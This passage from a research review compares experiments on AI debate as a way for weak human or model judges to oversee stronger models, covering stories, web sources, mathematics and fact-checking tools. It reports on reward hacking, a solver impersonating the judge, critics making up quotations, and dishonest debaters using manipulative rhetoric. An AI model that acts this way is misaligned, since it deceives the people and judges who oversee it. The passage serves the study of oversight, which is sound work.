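In a further test, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo debate with quotations only, with arguments only, and with both, and a model judged the results. The judge was less accurate with arguments only than with both, because the dishonest debater could lie more easily, and much more accurate with quotations only. On balance, the arguments helped the wrong answer, which fits the earlier finding that people did best with excerpts and no arguments. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in their main experiments because people find such debates more natural to read.

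This test compares verified quotations with none, so it cannot show what happens when an accurate quotation comes from a source that is wrong.

Human judges chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates, and Khan and colleagues read every one of those transcripts. In 67% of them, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, often missing a line in the story that proved the right answer or disproved the opponent's claim. In 26%, the honest debater failed to respond properly to the opponent, and in another, overlapping 26%, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations. Human debaters had made the same error in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, where the honest side left out important evidence in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong.

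Khan and colleagues take this as a reason for optimism, since better debaters should choose better quotations. But these debaters missed the line they needed even though they had the whole story. A debater using live search also has to find the right page before quoting from it.

### Hidden and visible evidence compared

Kenton and colleagues tested whether these results held for other kinds of question. They used nine sets of questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and four models as judges. Three sets came with an article that only the debaters could read. In the other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and college-level science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

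When judges could not see the article, debate beat both consultancy and unaided answering for all of them except the weakest, Gemma 7B, which did no better with debate than alone. But every judge did best when it read the whole article itself, including weak judges whose debaters were stronger models.

When nothing was hidden from the judge, debate still beat consultancy, but its advantage over the judge answering alone mostly disappeared. GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant change, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse when it judged debates between copies of itself. Judges still tended to be more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but the effect was smaller and less consistent across tasks than Khan and colleagues had found.

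Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases in which a model argued for the answer it would have chosen anyway. Having a second model argue against that answer made judges much more likely to notice when it was wrong, but somewhat less accurate when it was right. An opponent can therefore be useful even where debate doesn't raise average accuracy, particularly if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

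### Delivering evidence or checking it

These mixed results fit the idea that debaters help partly by delivering passages that the judge lacks, and not only by exposing each other's mistakes. Arnesen and colleagues separated the two effects more directly. They trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to debate and to act as a consultant on hidden stories, and tested it on 433 questions with a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained to judge. They compared four arrangements:

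- **Single consultancy.** This is the usual baseline. Accuracy was 68%.
- **Ensembled consultancy.** The judge rates a consultant for each answer separately, and the experimenters combine the two ratings. Accuracy was 72%.
- **Double consultancy.** The judge reads both consultants side by side, but neither consultant has seen the other's case. Accuracy was 75%.
- **Debate.** Each side can also reply to the other. Accuracy was 77%.

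Seven of the nine points between single consultancy and debate came without either side answering the other. The other two may not come from rebuttal either, because the debaters and consultants were trained differently. One-round debates, which leave no room for replies, produced judgments as accurate as two-round debates.

Extra rounds also added little in other experiments with model judges. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three, and Khan and colleagues found that model judges peaked after one or two. Extra rounds may help human judges more. In a quarter of the debates that human judges got wrong in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other. Llama 3 8B may also have been bad at rebuttal, since its replies often looked like refutations but seldom seemed to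 affect the verdict.

Debate can also help judges check answers when the debaters have no hidden material to pass on. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) showed judges programming problems and visual puzzles, each with a proposed solution. A critic then said whether it agreed with the solution and why. In three of five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over hearing from the solver alone. The score weights accuracy on right and wrong solutions equally. Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong solutions, and all of it came from the critic's first message.

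The other two pairings showed no gain. In both, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong, and the judge did less of its own checking when it had a critic. Among the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, one judge, gpt-oss-20B, had worked through the solution itself in 67–82% of those given without a critic but only 16–31% of those given with one.

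Much of the success of the story experiments probably came from debaters quoting passages the judge couldn't otherwise read, while checking helps under narrower conditions. A judge with a browser depends less on debaters for information. To match the 88% accuracy, a web debate would therefore have to rely more on the judge and the opponent checking what they were shown.

### Persuasion when both sides have the same facts

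A closed text does not protect the judge from rhetoric. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had models debate which of two suspects had committed the crime in a detective story. Both sides drew on the same facts and had instructions not to invent any. In some debates, one side also used a manipulative style:

- anchoring the judge on information from early in the debate
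- arguing at greater length
- using logical fallacies
- adding technical jargon.

Liu and colleagues assigned each style to the side accusing the culprit in some debates and to the side accusing an innocent suspect in others. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

The four manipulative styles moved verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If two sides were otherwise evenly matched, the manipulative one would win nearly 59% of the time. For comparison, debate's advantage over consultancy with human judges was 10 points in the experiment by Khan and colleagues. Estimates for each style ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was individually statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish which styles work.

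Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side was using a manipulative style. Those who did chose that side less often than those who didn't (48% against 63%). Participants who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. Attending to physical evidence may help, or better judges may just be more likely to mention it.

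The effect could be smaller in ordinary debates, because Liu and colleagues showed participants a manipulated debate only if it had already swayed at least one of six model judges and put off none of them. The styles helped honest and dishonest debaters alike, so the experiment shows that verdicts can depend on something other than the facts, but not that rhetoric favours lies.

Participants were also more accurate when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first (63% against 41%). This evidence is weaker because the study used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order. The honest side may have had an easier case in the two stories where it spoke first.

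### Training models to debate

Of the researchers discussed so far, only Arnesen and colleagues trained a model to debate. The others used people or prompted existing models. Training gives a model many more chances than prompting to discover what sways the judge.

When Arnesen and colleagues trained their model to win debates, judge accuracy rose by 4 points, although the training never rewarded accuracy. The trained debater quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as before. Training a consultant to persuade the same judge did not raise accuracy. By the end of training, 98% of what the consultant quoted in its second speech was repeated from its first.

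Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a much stronger model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, on competition-style mathematics. A smaller model, which did not change during training, judged whether each solution was right. In the baseline, the model wrote solutions and received a higher reward when the judge accepted them. In debate, the same model also played a critic, whose reward rose by as much as the solver's fell. The researchers knew the true answers but used them only to measure the results.

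Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge (reward hacking). Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. Before training was a third complete, about 90% of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or another participant. With a critic, the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong stayed about the same, and the solver's accuracy held up. The solver's peak accuracy was 74.7%, against 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers, so debate closed 45% of the gap between those two. Avoiding the later collapse matters more, because developers can't tell when to stop training without known answers.

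This success depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won nearly every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably produces this kind of exploitation by default. The critic's instructions were to be honest and confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them anyway because it was rewarded for winning.

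They also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. The critic then routinely made up quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable and the solver more accurate, unlike the experiments in which rebuttals added nothing. A reply may matter most when the judge can't catch a false accusation on its own.

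A mathematics problem is even more self-contained than a story, since the judge can in principle work out the answer from the question. A made-up quotation from the problem is also easy to expose. Nobody in these experiments trained a debater to win by choosing among real sources, so the results don't show whether training to win would teach it to find better evidence or more convincing bad evidence.

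### Why a closed text favours the truth

Part of the honest debater's advantage in these experiments comes from having a complete story, because what it leaves out can count as evidence. In one debate from the two-round study by Parrish and colleagues, a writer claimed that an alien ship was delivering its passengers to bounty hunters. The other side replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters. Anyone with the text can confirm this, and an opponent who disagrees only has to quote the line. On the web, a debater who finds no page supporting a claim may have searched badly.

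A story is also mostly consistent, because one author made its events fit together. If two quotations seem to conflict, reading more of the story usually resolves the conflict, whereas reading more of two conflicting web pages may not show which is wrong.

Finally, the researchers chose questions that the story could settle, since it is the only source on its own events. Khan and colleagues kept only questions on which every reader with unlimited time had picked the same answer and called it unambiguous. The honest debater therefore always had a case that careful readers accepted. Even so, some answers depended on inference, and these were harder to defend with quotations. Liu and colleagues used detective stories in which the reader has to work out who the culprit is, and they paired the culprit with the innocent suspect whom readers most often blamed. Both sides could build a case from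 true facts, as two debaters with a search engine often can.

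## Experiments in which debaters cite web pages to human judges

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, by Rahman and colleagues, reports the closest published test of debate over web pages. Two models argued over claims about COVID-19, citing a fixed set of web pages that included both accurate information and misinformation, and people judged whether each claim was true. Judges became more accurate after debates and slightly less accurate after consultancies. The experiment can't show how much the web pages contributed, because the models had them in every session.

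### A pool of true and false sources

A non-expert could plausibly get any of the 121 claims wrong. One was that hydroxychloroquine consistently improves the prognosis of hospital patients, and another was that people who don't feel ill may carry as much virus as those with symptoms. The researchers left out vague claims and claims that were true only at one stage of the pandemic.

For each claim, they collected the top 15 Google results and ran extra searches when misinformation was hard to find. Search results show only a snippet of each page, so they had GPT-4o expand the snippets into passages long enough to cite. The debaters' prompts included the finished pool, which contained factual sources for the true version of the claim and misinformation for the false version.

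Two copies of GPT-4o debated in three rounds, first making opening arguments, then replying to each other, then closing. Consultancies also ran for three rounds, with one copy of GPT-4o as the consultant. The consultant's instructions described winning as "the primary objective, not absolute honesty". Judges said whether the claim was true and how confident they were, both before the session and at the end. They saw the phrases and web addresses that the models cited but could not open the pages.

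Rahman and colleagues recruited the judges from a survey of 650 people in the United States. They chose 68 for the consultancies, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The sceptics believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work. Each judge received claims related to their own survey answers, so that they would already have a view on the topic. The consultancies produced 448 usable sessions. Later, 51 of the judges also judged debates, which produced another 448 sessions.

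### What happened to the judges' answers

| Protocol | Correct before | Correct after | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | +6.9 points |
| Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% | −1.4 points |

After the sessions, debate judges were 10.1 points more accurate than consultancy judges. The 95% confidence interval for that gap is about 4 to 16 points if every session is treated as independent, but this is only approximate because each person judged several claims. Debate judges were already 1.8 points ahead before anyone had read an argument.

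Judges' average accuracy changed little in consultancy because larger shifts in both directions partly offset each other. When judges began with the right answer and met a single consultant who argued for the wrong one using a mixed pool of sources, only 49.3% still had the right answer at the end. Consultants who argued for the truth must have corrected many other judges, or the average would have fallen much further.

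Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points among judges with mainstream beliefs and 4.7 points among sceptics, but this is only weak evidence that debate is more helpful to people who already trust the scientific consensus. In debates, the two groups were about equally accurate. In consultancies, the odds that a mainstream judge was right were 0.70 times those of a sceptic, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.42 to 1.10. A test of whether the protocol changed the gap between the groups gave p = 0.13, so the pattern could be due to chance.

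After debates, judges were also better at knowing when they were right, as measured by the Brier score. This is the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better, and always reporting 50% would score 0.25. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335, leaving judges considerably more overconfident but no more accurate than before.

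Even the debate judges' confidence was a poor guide to whether a particular answer was correct. If they had reported 70% confidence every time, matching their overall accuracy, their Brier score would have been 0.21.

### How the debaters used their evidence

Two models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, read the transcripts and rated how much each side relied on various persuasion techniques. Debaters mostly presented evidence that conflicted with the opposing position. Both raters found this in about 67% of debates, compared with 43–56% of consultancies, depending on the judge's beliefs and whether the consultant was right. Debaters also pointed out fallacies or inconsistencies more often than consultants did, though in only 7–8% of debates. Appeals to emotion were rare, even though the consultant's instructions permitted them.

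In consultancies, consultants arguing for the wrong answer relied less on conflicting evidence than those arguing for the right one (43% versus 52% with sceptical judges, and 48% versus 56% with mainstream judges). They more often urged judges to think critically about what they had heard, which a consultant can do without good evidence by casting doubt on the accepted view. These comparisons are based on ratings by models, one of which had also written the arguments.

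The larger share of conflicting evidence fits the idea that an opponent brings out facts a consultant would leave out, but it doesn't establish that those facts changed the verdict. Khan and colleagues had tested the effect of quotations from stories by removing them from some debates to see whether judges then did worse. The researchers here did not do the same with the web evidence.

### Citations that nobody checked

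Rahman and colleagues had the models mark their evidence, as in the story experiments, but the marks were less strictly defined. In the instructions for some model judges, evidence counted as verified if it came with a highlighted phrase and a web address, although no program compared the phrase with the page.

The debaters hadn't seen the pages either, only passages that GPT-4o had expanded from search results. The researchers took care to keep the passages faithful to the originals. But if GPT-4o had added a detail that wasn't on a page, a debater could have cited it in good faith, and neither the opponent nor the judge could have discovered the error.

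Human judges could therefore rely on little except their own knowledge, the name of the website, and what the opponent said about the source. Of the four checks on a citation, the pool covered only whether the source existed. Judges could not confirm its wording, whether it supported the claim, or whether it was true. The gain from debate is more notable because judges improved without these checks, but the experiment provides little evidence about judges who can follow a link and read the page.

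### Weaknesses in the comparison

Every debater and every consultant had sources, so the experiment compares two ways of using web material. Measuring the effect of the material would have required a comparison in which the same models argued about the same claims without it. Debate might have raised accuracy by seven points even without sources, because GPT-4o had learned a good deal about COVID-19 in training and could have argued from memory.

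Supplying the sources also removed the search step, where web access could do the most harm or the most good. A dishonest debater using live search might find nothing credible, or might find a better source than any in the pool. Here, the researchers made sure both debaters had something to cite, and the honest debater could also read the misinformation in advance and prepare a reply. In the small model of sources described earlier, this sets both sides' chances of having a source close to 1, so a judge who knew nothing would have to guess unless one side discredited the other's source. Live search might make the judge's task easier or harder, depending on how unequal the two sides' results were.

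The choice of judges raises a separate problem. Rahman and colleagues picked the 51 debate judges from the 68 consultancy judges, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Before judging any debates, these people had judged an average of more than six consultancies on the same subject. They may have been better at weighing arguments, or may have learned from the consultancies that the model was sometimes wrong.

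The two sets of judges started with similar accuracy, which suggests that the debate judges didn't know more about COVID-19 to begin with. They may still have been better at using what they read. Comparing debates only with the consultancies judged by the same 51 people would remove the effect of selection, but not of practice. Randomly assigning judges to protocols would have dealt with both.

None of this affects the comparison of debate judges with their own earlier answers, which showed a 6.9-point rise. But that comparison has no control group of similar people who reconsidered the claim without a debate, and reconsidering alone might change some answers.

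### Model judges and climate claims

The researchers also gave the COVID-19 debates to model judges. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time, and Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, was right 70.7% of the time. Both were about as accurate as the human judges. Qwen's accuracy was 19 percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy.

Some model judges also received a profile of a real participant, giving the person's age, politics, education and beliefs about COVID-19. With these profiles, GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 77.3%. Accuracy didn't fall when the debaters could also read the profile and tailor their arguments to it (78.5%), even though this let the dishonest debater appeal to the judge's prejudices.

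On the same debates, the model and human judges gave the same verdict 67.9% of the time without profiles and 66.1% with them, so the profiles did not make the model a good substitute for the person described. GPT-4o was judging copies of itself, so these debates don't represent a weak judge supervising a strong model. Its verdicts also depended on which side spoke first.

At first, only models judged the claims about climate change, which were 184 real statements from the Climate-FEVER collection. About four in five were true, so a judge who called every claim true would score about 80%, and raw accuracy would be a poor measure of skill. The final version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, published at NeurIPS, adds human judges for the climate claims. It reports that debate's advantage over consultancy was 4–10% across the two subjects and leaves the main COVID-19 results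 unchanged. The gap for COVID-19 was ten points, so the advantage for climate change was presumably the 4%, less than half as large.

### Debate from the models' own knowledge

Carro and colleagues tested human judges without giving the debaters any sources. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. Each participant judged one debate.

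The pairs of statements were designed to challenge a broader belief. For example, someone who thinks supersonic passenger aircraft never existed will probably also believe that American policy in the 1970s only funded exploratory research. The true statement in that pair is that the policy restricted an existing market. About half the judges began with the correct broader belief and half with the false one, so the experiment could show judges being persuaded away from the truth as well as towards it.

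Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.028). These percentages are consistent with 38 of 92 judges being right before the debate and 53 after. Consultancy raised judges' confidence but not their accuracy, as it had in the COVID-19 experiment.

The debate group improved a lot, but it began below 50% accuracy, so a debate that left every judge guessing would have raised its accuracy to about 50%. With 92 judges, the final score of 57.6% is not clearly above that. The consultancy group started ten points higher and had less to gain from guessing. Debate judges finished about nine points more accurate than consultancy judges, but with groups of this size, the 95% interval runs from roughly −6 to +24 points. The evidence that debate changed people's answers is therefore stronger than the evidence that it left them more accurate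 than consultancy did.

Two further results suggest that judges took something useful from the debates. Across the ordinary debates and those followed by group discussion, judges were right 61.3% of the time, while those who reported at least 75% confidence were right 74.0% of the time. Carro and colleagues also asked a separate group about a related statement that the debate hadn't covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

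Combining several judges' verdicts produced the best results. With each judge's vote weighted by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting the judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. When judges can't check citations, independent votes may catch more mistakes than a discussion in which one confident person sways the rest, but nobody has tested this with web sources.

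### Why models gained less than people

Most of the model judges in that experiment gained little from debate, and some got worse. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Gemini 3 Flash's rise from 92.9% to 96.0% was not statistically significant. Consultancy was no better for Claude Sonnet 4, whose accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6%.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The stronger models had probably been trained on the relevant facts, so the debaters had little to add. Elasky and colleagues explain part of the gain in the story experiments the same way.

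To test model judges that were more often wrong, the researchers instructed them to hold either a true or a false general belief about each topic. Debate moved Claude Sonnet 4 further towards its assigned belief, with accuracy rising from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was true and falling from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was false. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to correct. Its accuracy with false beliefs rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, and its average across both kinds of belief rose from 50.3% to 60.1%. A model told to believe something may not respond to evidence as a sincere believer would. The researchers also told judges to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons, and models may have balanced the two instructions differently.

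The debaters' memories served human judges much as a source would. Claude Opus 4.5 could recall facts about supersonic aircraft that most participants had never heard, but a judge could tell a recalled fact from an invented one only by noticing whether the opponent disputed it. The researchers also wrote the true and false statements themselves, without having experts in each field confirm them.

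### Why subtracting one result from the other fails

It is tempting to treat these experiments as two halves of a single test, one with web sources and one without.

| | Rahman and colleagues | Carro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | COVID-19 | Little-known science and technology |
| Debaters | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Evidence | Supplied web material | The models' own knowledge |
| Judging | Several debates each, after consultancies | One debate each |
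| Debate, before and after | 63.2% to 70.1% | 41.3% to 57.6% |
| Consultancy, before and after | 61.4% to 60.0% | 51.3% to 48.8% |

The apparent effect of sources, including its direction, depends on the measure. Debate raised judges' accuracy by 6.9 points with sources and 16.3 points without them, which would suggest that sources reduced the gain by about nine points. But debate's final advantage over consultancy was ten points with sources and about nine without, which would suggest that they made almost no difference.

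Neither calculation isolates the effect of the sources, because nearly everything else differed too. Most judges had heard years of argument about COVID-19 and held firm opinions, while few would have had reason to think about mirror life. People without settled opinions may be easier to correct. Claude Opus 4.5 is also a much later and stronger model than GPT-4o, and in the story experiments by Khan and colleagues, judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive. If that happened here, the stronger debaters could have hidden a benefit of the sources.

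The judges' different starting accuracies also make the studies harder to compare, because a group that begins at 41% has more wrong answers to correct than one that begins at 63%. Debate reduced the number of wrong answers by about 28% in the experiment without sources and by about 19% in the one with them. The difference between the studies is smaller when measured this way, but it remains, and there is no reason to think that a harder set of COVID-19 claims would have given the same proportion.

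In both experiments, human judges became more accurate after hearing two opposed models, but not after hearing one. This held whether the models cited web addresses or argued from memory, which suggests that the benefit of an opponent doesn't depend on either kind of evidence.

### Debaters that search while they argue

No published experiment appears to have let two opposed debaters search the open web live and measured whether a human judge then found the right answer. Several recent debate experiments exclude search by design. Liu and colleagues chose detective stories partly because both sides could work from the same fixed evidence without looking anything up. Kenton and colleagues used mathematics debates for training and told the judge that nobody had access to search. They also told the judge to reject any solution that relied on an advanced published result without proving it, and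 warned that the solver might cite results that didn't exist. That rule avoids the problem of false citations, but it only works where a debater can prove the result from scratch.

Han, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Detection*, came closer with a system called ED2D. One team of GPT-4o agents is assigned to argue that a claim is true, and another that it is fake. During the debate, the system picks out up to five people, things or relationships mentioned in the claim and searches Wikipedia for each. A model labels the passages it finds as supporting the claim, refuting it or neutral, and the teams use them in their arguments. A panel of model judges then scores the debate and gives a verdict.

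Unlike the COVID-19 experiment, this one included debates without retrieval. On 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had assessed in the first half of 2025, retrieving evidence raised the accuracy of debate from 74.1% to 77.9%, or 17 more correct verdicts. GPT-4o answering alone improved more, from 60.0% to 69.4%, so debate's lead shrank from about 14 points to 8.5. Some of the original lead may have come from information that the model could also look up.

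These figures come from model judges, and Wikipedia is a much safer source than the wider web. Its editors remove many false statements, so a team defending a false claim often has to argue about the evidence instead of citing a page that agrees with it. In a debate about whether flushing a toilet with the lid open releases germs into the air, one team cited Wikipedia's summaries of research on airborne droplets. The other team replied that the research didn't directly show that this made people ill. The panel sided with the first team.

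Han and colleagues also compared how ED2D's debate transcripts and professional editors' fact-checks affected people. The transcripts were about as persuasive as the fact-checks when ED2D had reached the right verdict. When it was wrong, the transcripts could reinforce people's mistaken beliefs, even if those people also saw an accurate explanation by a human. ED2D was wrong on 99 of the 448 claims (22%). The experiment doesn't measure how well people judge a debate for themselves, because participants also learned which side the system thought had won. But it shows that a debate containing retrieved evidence can mislead readers when a model judge has backed the wrong side.

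*Tool-MAD* (2026) describes a system in which one of two agents uses live search and the other retrieves material from a fixed collection. Each agent first answers whether a claim is true, then revises its answer after reading the other's response. A model judge decides the answer only if they still disagree after a set number of rounds. Neither agent has to defend an assigned answer, so neither has a reason to search for pages that support a claim it has found to be false.

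## Experiments in which the judge can search or check facts

A judge who can look things up doesn't have to rely on what the debaters choose to quote. The judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* could not open the pages that the models cited, so the experiment did not test whether checking would have helped them. Other experiments have given people or models a search engine or a fact-checker, and most found little or no benefit. Only two of these involved full debates, and the debaters in those two did not cite web pages.

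### Expert questions that a search engine does not settle

Some questions are too hard for a non-expert even with web access. Rein and colleagues (2023) showed this with *GPQA*, the 448 science questions from Bowman's group. Specialists in a question's field answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, even with unrestricted web access and an average of more than half an hour per question. Guessing among the four options would have scored 25%.

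Bowman's talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, suggests that searching helped so little because the questions depend on difficult concepts and on working knowledge that specialists seldom write down. For example, someone can look up every term in a question about a chemical reaction and still not know what a practising chemist would expect to go wrong.

Rein and colleagues set out to collect questions that outsiders could not answer by searching, so the 34% doesn't show how often search fails on ordinary questions. Nobody was trying to mislead the outsiders, either. But on questions this hard, a judge with a search engine would still depend heavily on the debaters. Bowman's group planned to test debate on GPQA, but the models available in 2023 weren't good enough, since GPT-4 with search scored only 39%. Later models score far higher, so this is no longer an obstacle.

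### Non-programmers with a search box

In 2024, researchers at New York University tried a different subject in which the judge knew much less than the debaters. They showed non-programmers a short computer function, an input and two possible outputs, and asked which output was correct. The judges could search the web with Bing.

The researchers ran two pilots. In each, five people judged two debates and two consultancies apiece, for a total of ten debates and ten consultancies. All five had worked on the debate experiments by Khan and colleagues, so they knew the format. They hardly used the web, visiting 0.95 sites on average in the first pilot and 0.7 in the second.

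The task may explain some of this. A judge can look up what a symbol in the code means, but is unlikely to find a page that lists what this function returns for this input. Running the function would have settled the question. One judge found the answer by working through the steps by hand.

Other judges simply noticed that a model's argument made no sense. In one session, a function that counted sentences beginning with "I" was given the input "Hello world", so the correct output was 0. A consultant arguing for 1 appealed to the function's "abstract" logic and a metaphorical reading of the text, which made the judge suspicious. In another session, a debater admitted that its own answer was implausible.

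The researchers concluded that the setting was invalid, and did not count the pilots as a negative result for debate. They had included consultancy partly to test the set-up. If the models knew things that the judges couldn't assess, dishonest consultants should often have misled the judges, but the judges did well in consultancies.

Making the task harder didn't fix this. The second pilot used more difficult programs and replaced GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3 Opus. Claude 3 Opus refused any prompt that hinted at deception, so the researchers removed the instructions to mislead. They also gave the dishonest model a doctored record of the program's steps that supported the wrong output. The dishonest model still made obvious mistakes, and the honest model made many too. For example, one consultant said that 14 was less than 5.

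Each pilot had only ten debates and ten consultancies, so the researchers could not have detected anything less than a huge difference. The more useful finding for web debates is that judges who have a search box may not use it. Readers could therefore learn very little about the effect of searching from an experiment that reports only that judges had web access.

A judge who doesn't know what to look up could ask each debater for suggestions. An honest debater would have good reason to suggest a search that shows its opponent is wrong. A later experiment tested a weaker version of this idea, in which the model whose answer was in doubt made the suggestions.

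### Researching a single model's answer

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people who knew that a model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Unlike an ordinary consultant, this model gave its own answer, and was right on 75% of questions. Anyone who copied its answers would score 75%, so checking them was worthwhile only if it led to a higher score.

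In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Without outside sources, they gave an initial answer, questioned GPT-3.5 and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have done better by copying the model's answers.

Half of these people first read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer, much like a one-round debate with no replies. They scored 73% and the others 69%, but the difference in overall accuracy was not statistically significant. The arguments did help on questions that the model got wrong (p < 0.001), but Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. Kenton and colleagues had found the same pattern with model judges, along with a loss of accuracy when the model was right. Recchia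 and colleagues found no such loss, but the people who read both arguments gave less accurate probabilities overall and trusted the model less, even though it was usually right.

Each person answered one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 were right. In 20 of those 72 conversations, the model had switched to arguing for the right answer. In 40, people either pieced the answer together from several replies or caught the model contradicting itself, a method that works only on models that argue inconsistently.

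The second study added the web. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. The subjects were contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban. The researchers had reworded or newly written the questions so that nobody could find the answer by pasting one into a search engine. For each question, participants went through four steps:

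1. They said how likely each of the two answers was to be correct.
2. They read GPT-4's answer and its reasoning. Half of them also read six questions that GPT-4 suggested researching to check its answer.
3. They gave new probabilities.
4. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using any AI system, and gave their final probabilities.

Participants earned $17.50 per question, so they had more reason to take care than most survey participants. Those with the suggested questions scored 73% and those without scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both groups did about as well as if they had copied GPT-4, even though their research would have totaled roughly 1,700 hours if everyone took the full 20 minutes.

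Among people without the suggested questions, doing research roughly doubled the odds they gave to the correct answer. But GPT-4 was right three-quarters of the time, so anything that made people trust it more would have had a similar effect. Research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less in those cases than when it was right, so they did pick up some signs of error, but not enough to make them more accurate than the model.

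The conference version, *Confirmation Bias* by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), quotes participants' explanations. Many became more confident because they had found nothing that contradicted the model. One found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be right. Finding nothing would be good evidence if errors were easy to find in 20 minutes, but a non-expert could easily miss an error about surgery or the law of evidence in that time.

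GPT-4's suggestions for checking its answers were not much use. Experts reviewed the suggestions for the 12 questions it had answered wrongly, and thought only 39% would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. They thought the same of only 55% of those GPT-4 had marked as high priority. In the first of two waves of participants, people who received the suggestions did slightly worse than those who didn't (72% against 74%, p = 0.027). The difference disappeared in the second wave, when the researchers changed the instructions and added a $15 bonus for each correct answer. People still became more confident in wrong answers despite the bonus.

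Recchia and colleagues also asked ten people to research the same questions without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73%, the same as the people who had GPT-4's help. Two scored about 90%, higher than all 106 people in the main study, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Because this group was small and recruited separately, the result doesn't show that seeing the model's answer made people search less well. It does suggest having judges do some research before they hear any arguments.

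A debate might protect judges from this bias, since the honest debater has an incentive to point out the page that contradicts its opponent. Recchia and colleagues say that the bias may not carry over to stronger methods of oversight or to expert judges. But judges who can guess which answer the model would have given on its own may favour that answer before the debate starts. Carro and colleagues found that judges who were less confident beforehand gained more from debate, which fits this concern.

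In an earlier, more encouraging experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who questioned a model outscored both the model alone and people working without it. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that people asked fewer questions on the factual items they got right than on those they got wrong (an average of 4.5 turns against 5.6). They suggest that people answered the questions they already knew and copied the model on the rest. Harder questions also take longer, so the difference doesn't show that asking more questions did any harm. But if the explanation is right, the method would stop working once the model could answer every question its judge could.

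### Fact checks that made judges worse

A search engine returns pages that the judge still has to interpret. A 2026 experiment gave judges a simpler tool, a fact-checker that answered their questions about a text they could not see. The texts were page-long descriptions of three fictional continents, with their own governments, histories and disputes, so no judge could already know the answers. Judges had to combine several facts to answer the debated questions, such as whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened one country's economy relative to another's.

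Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, read the description and debated 106 questions for three rounds. The experimenter ran each debate three times. The judge was either another copy of the same model or Llama 3 8B, a much smaller one. After reading the transcript, the judge could ask the fact-checker whether the text supported a statement. The fact-checker, also a copy of the 70B model, could reply "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

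The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

| Checks allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | Not tested |

The larger judge picked the wrong side in about 30 of 318 debates when it had two checks, compared with six when it had none. The experimenter read the debates in which checking had changed a right verdict to a wrong one and found two main causes.

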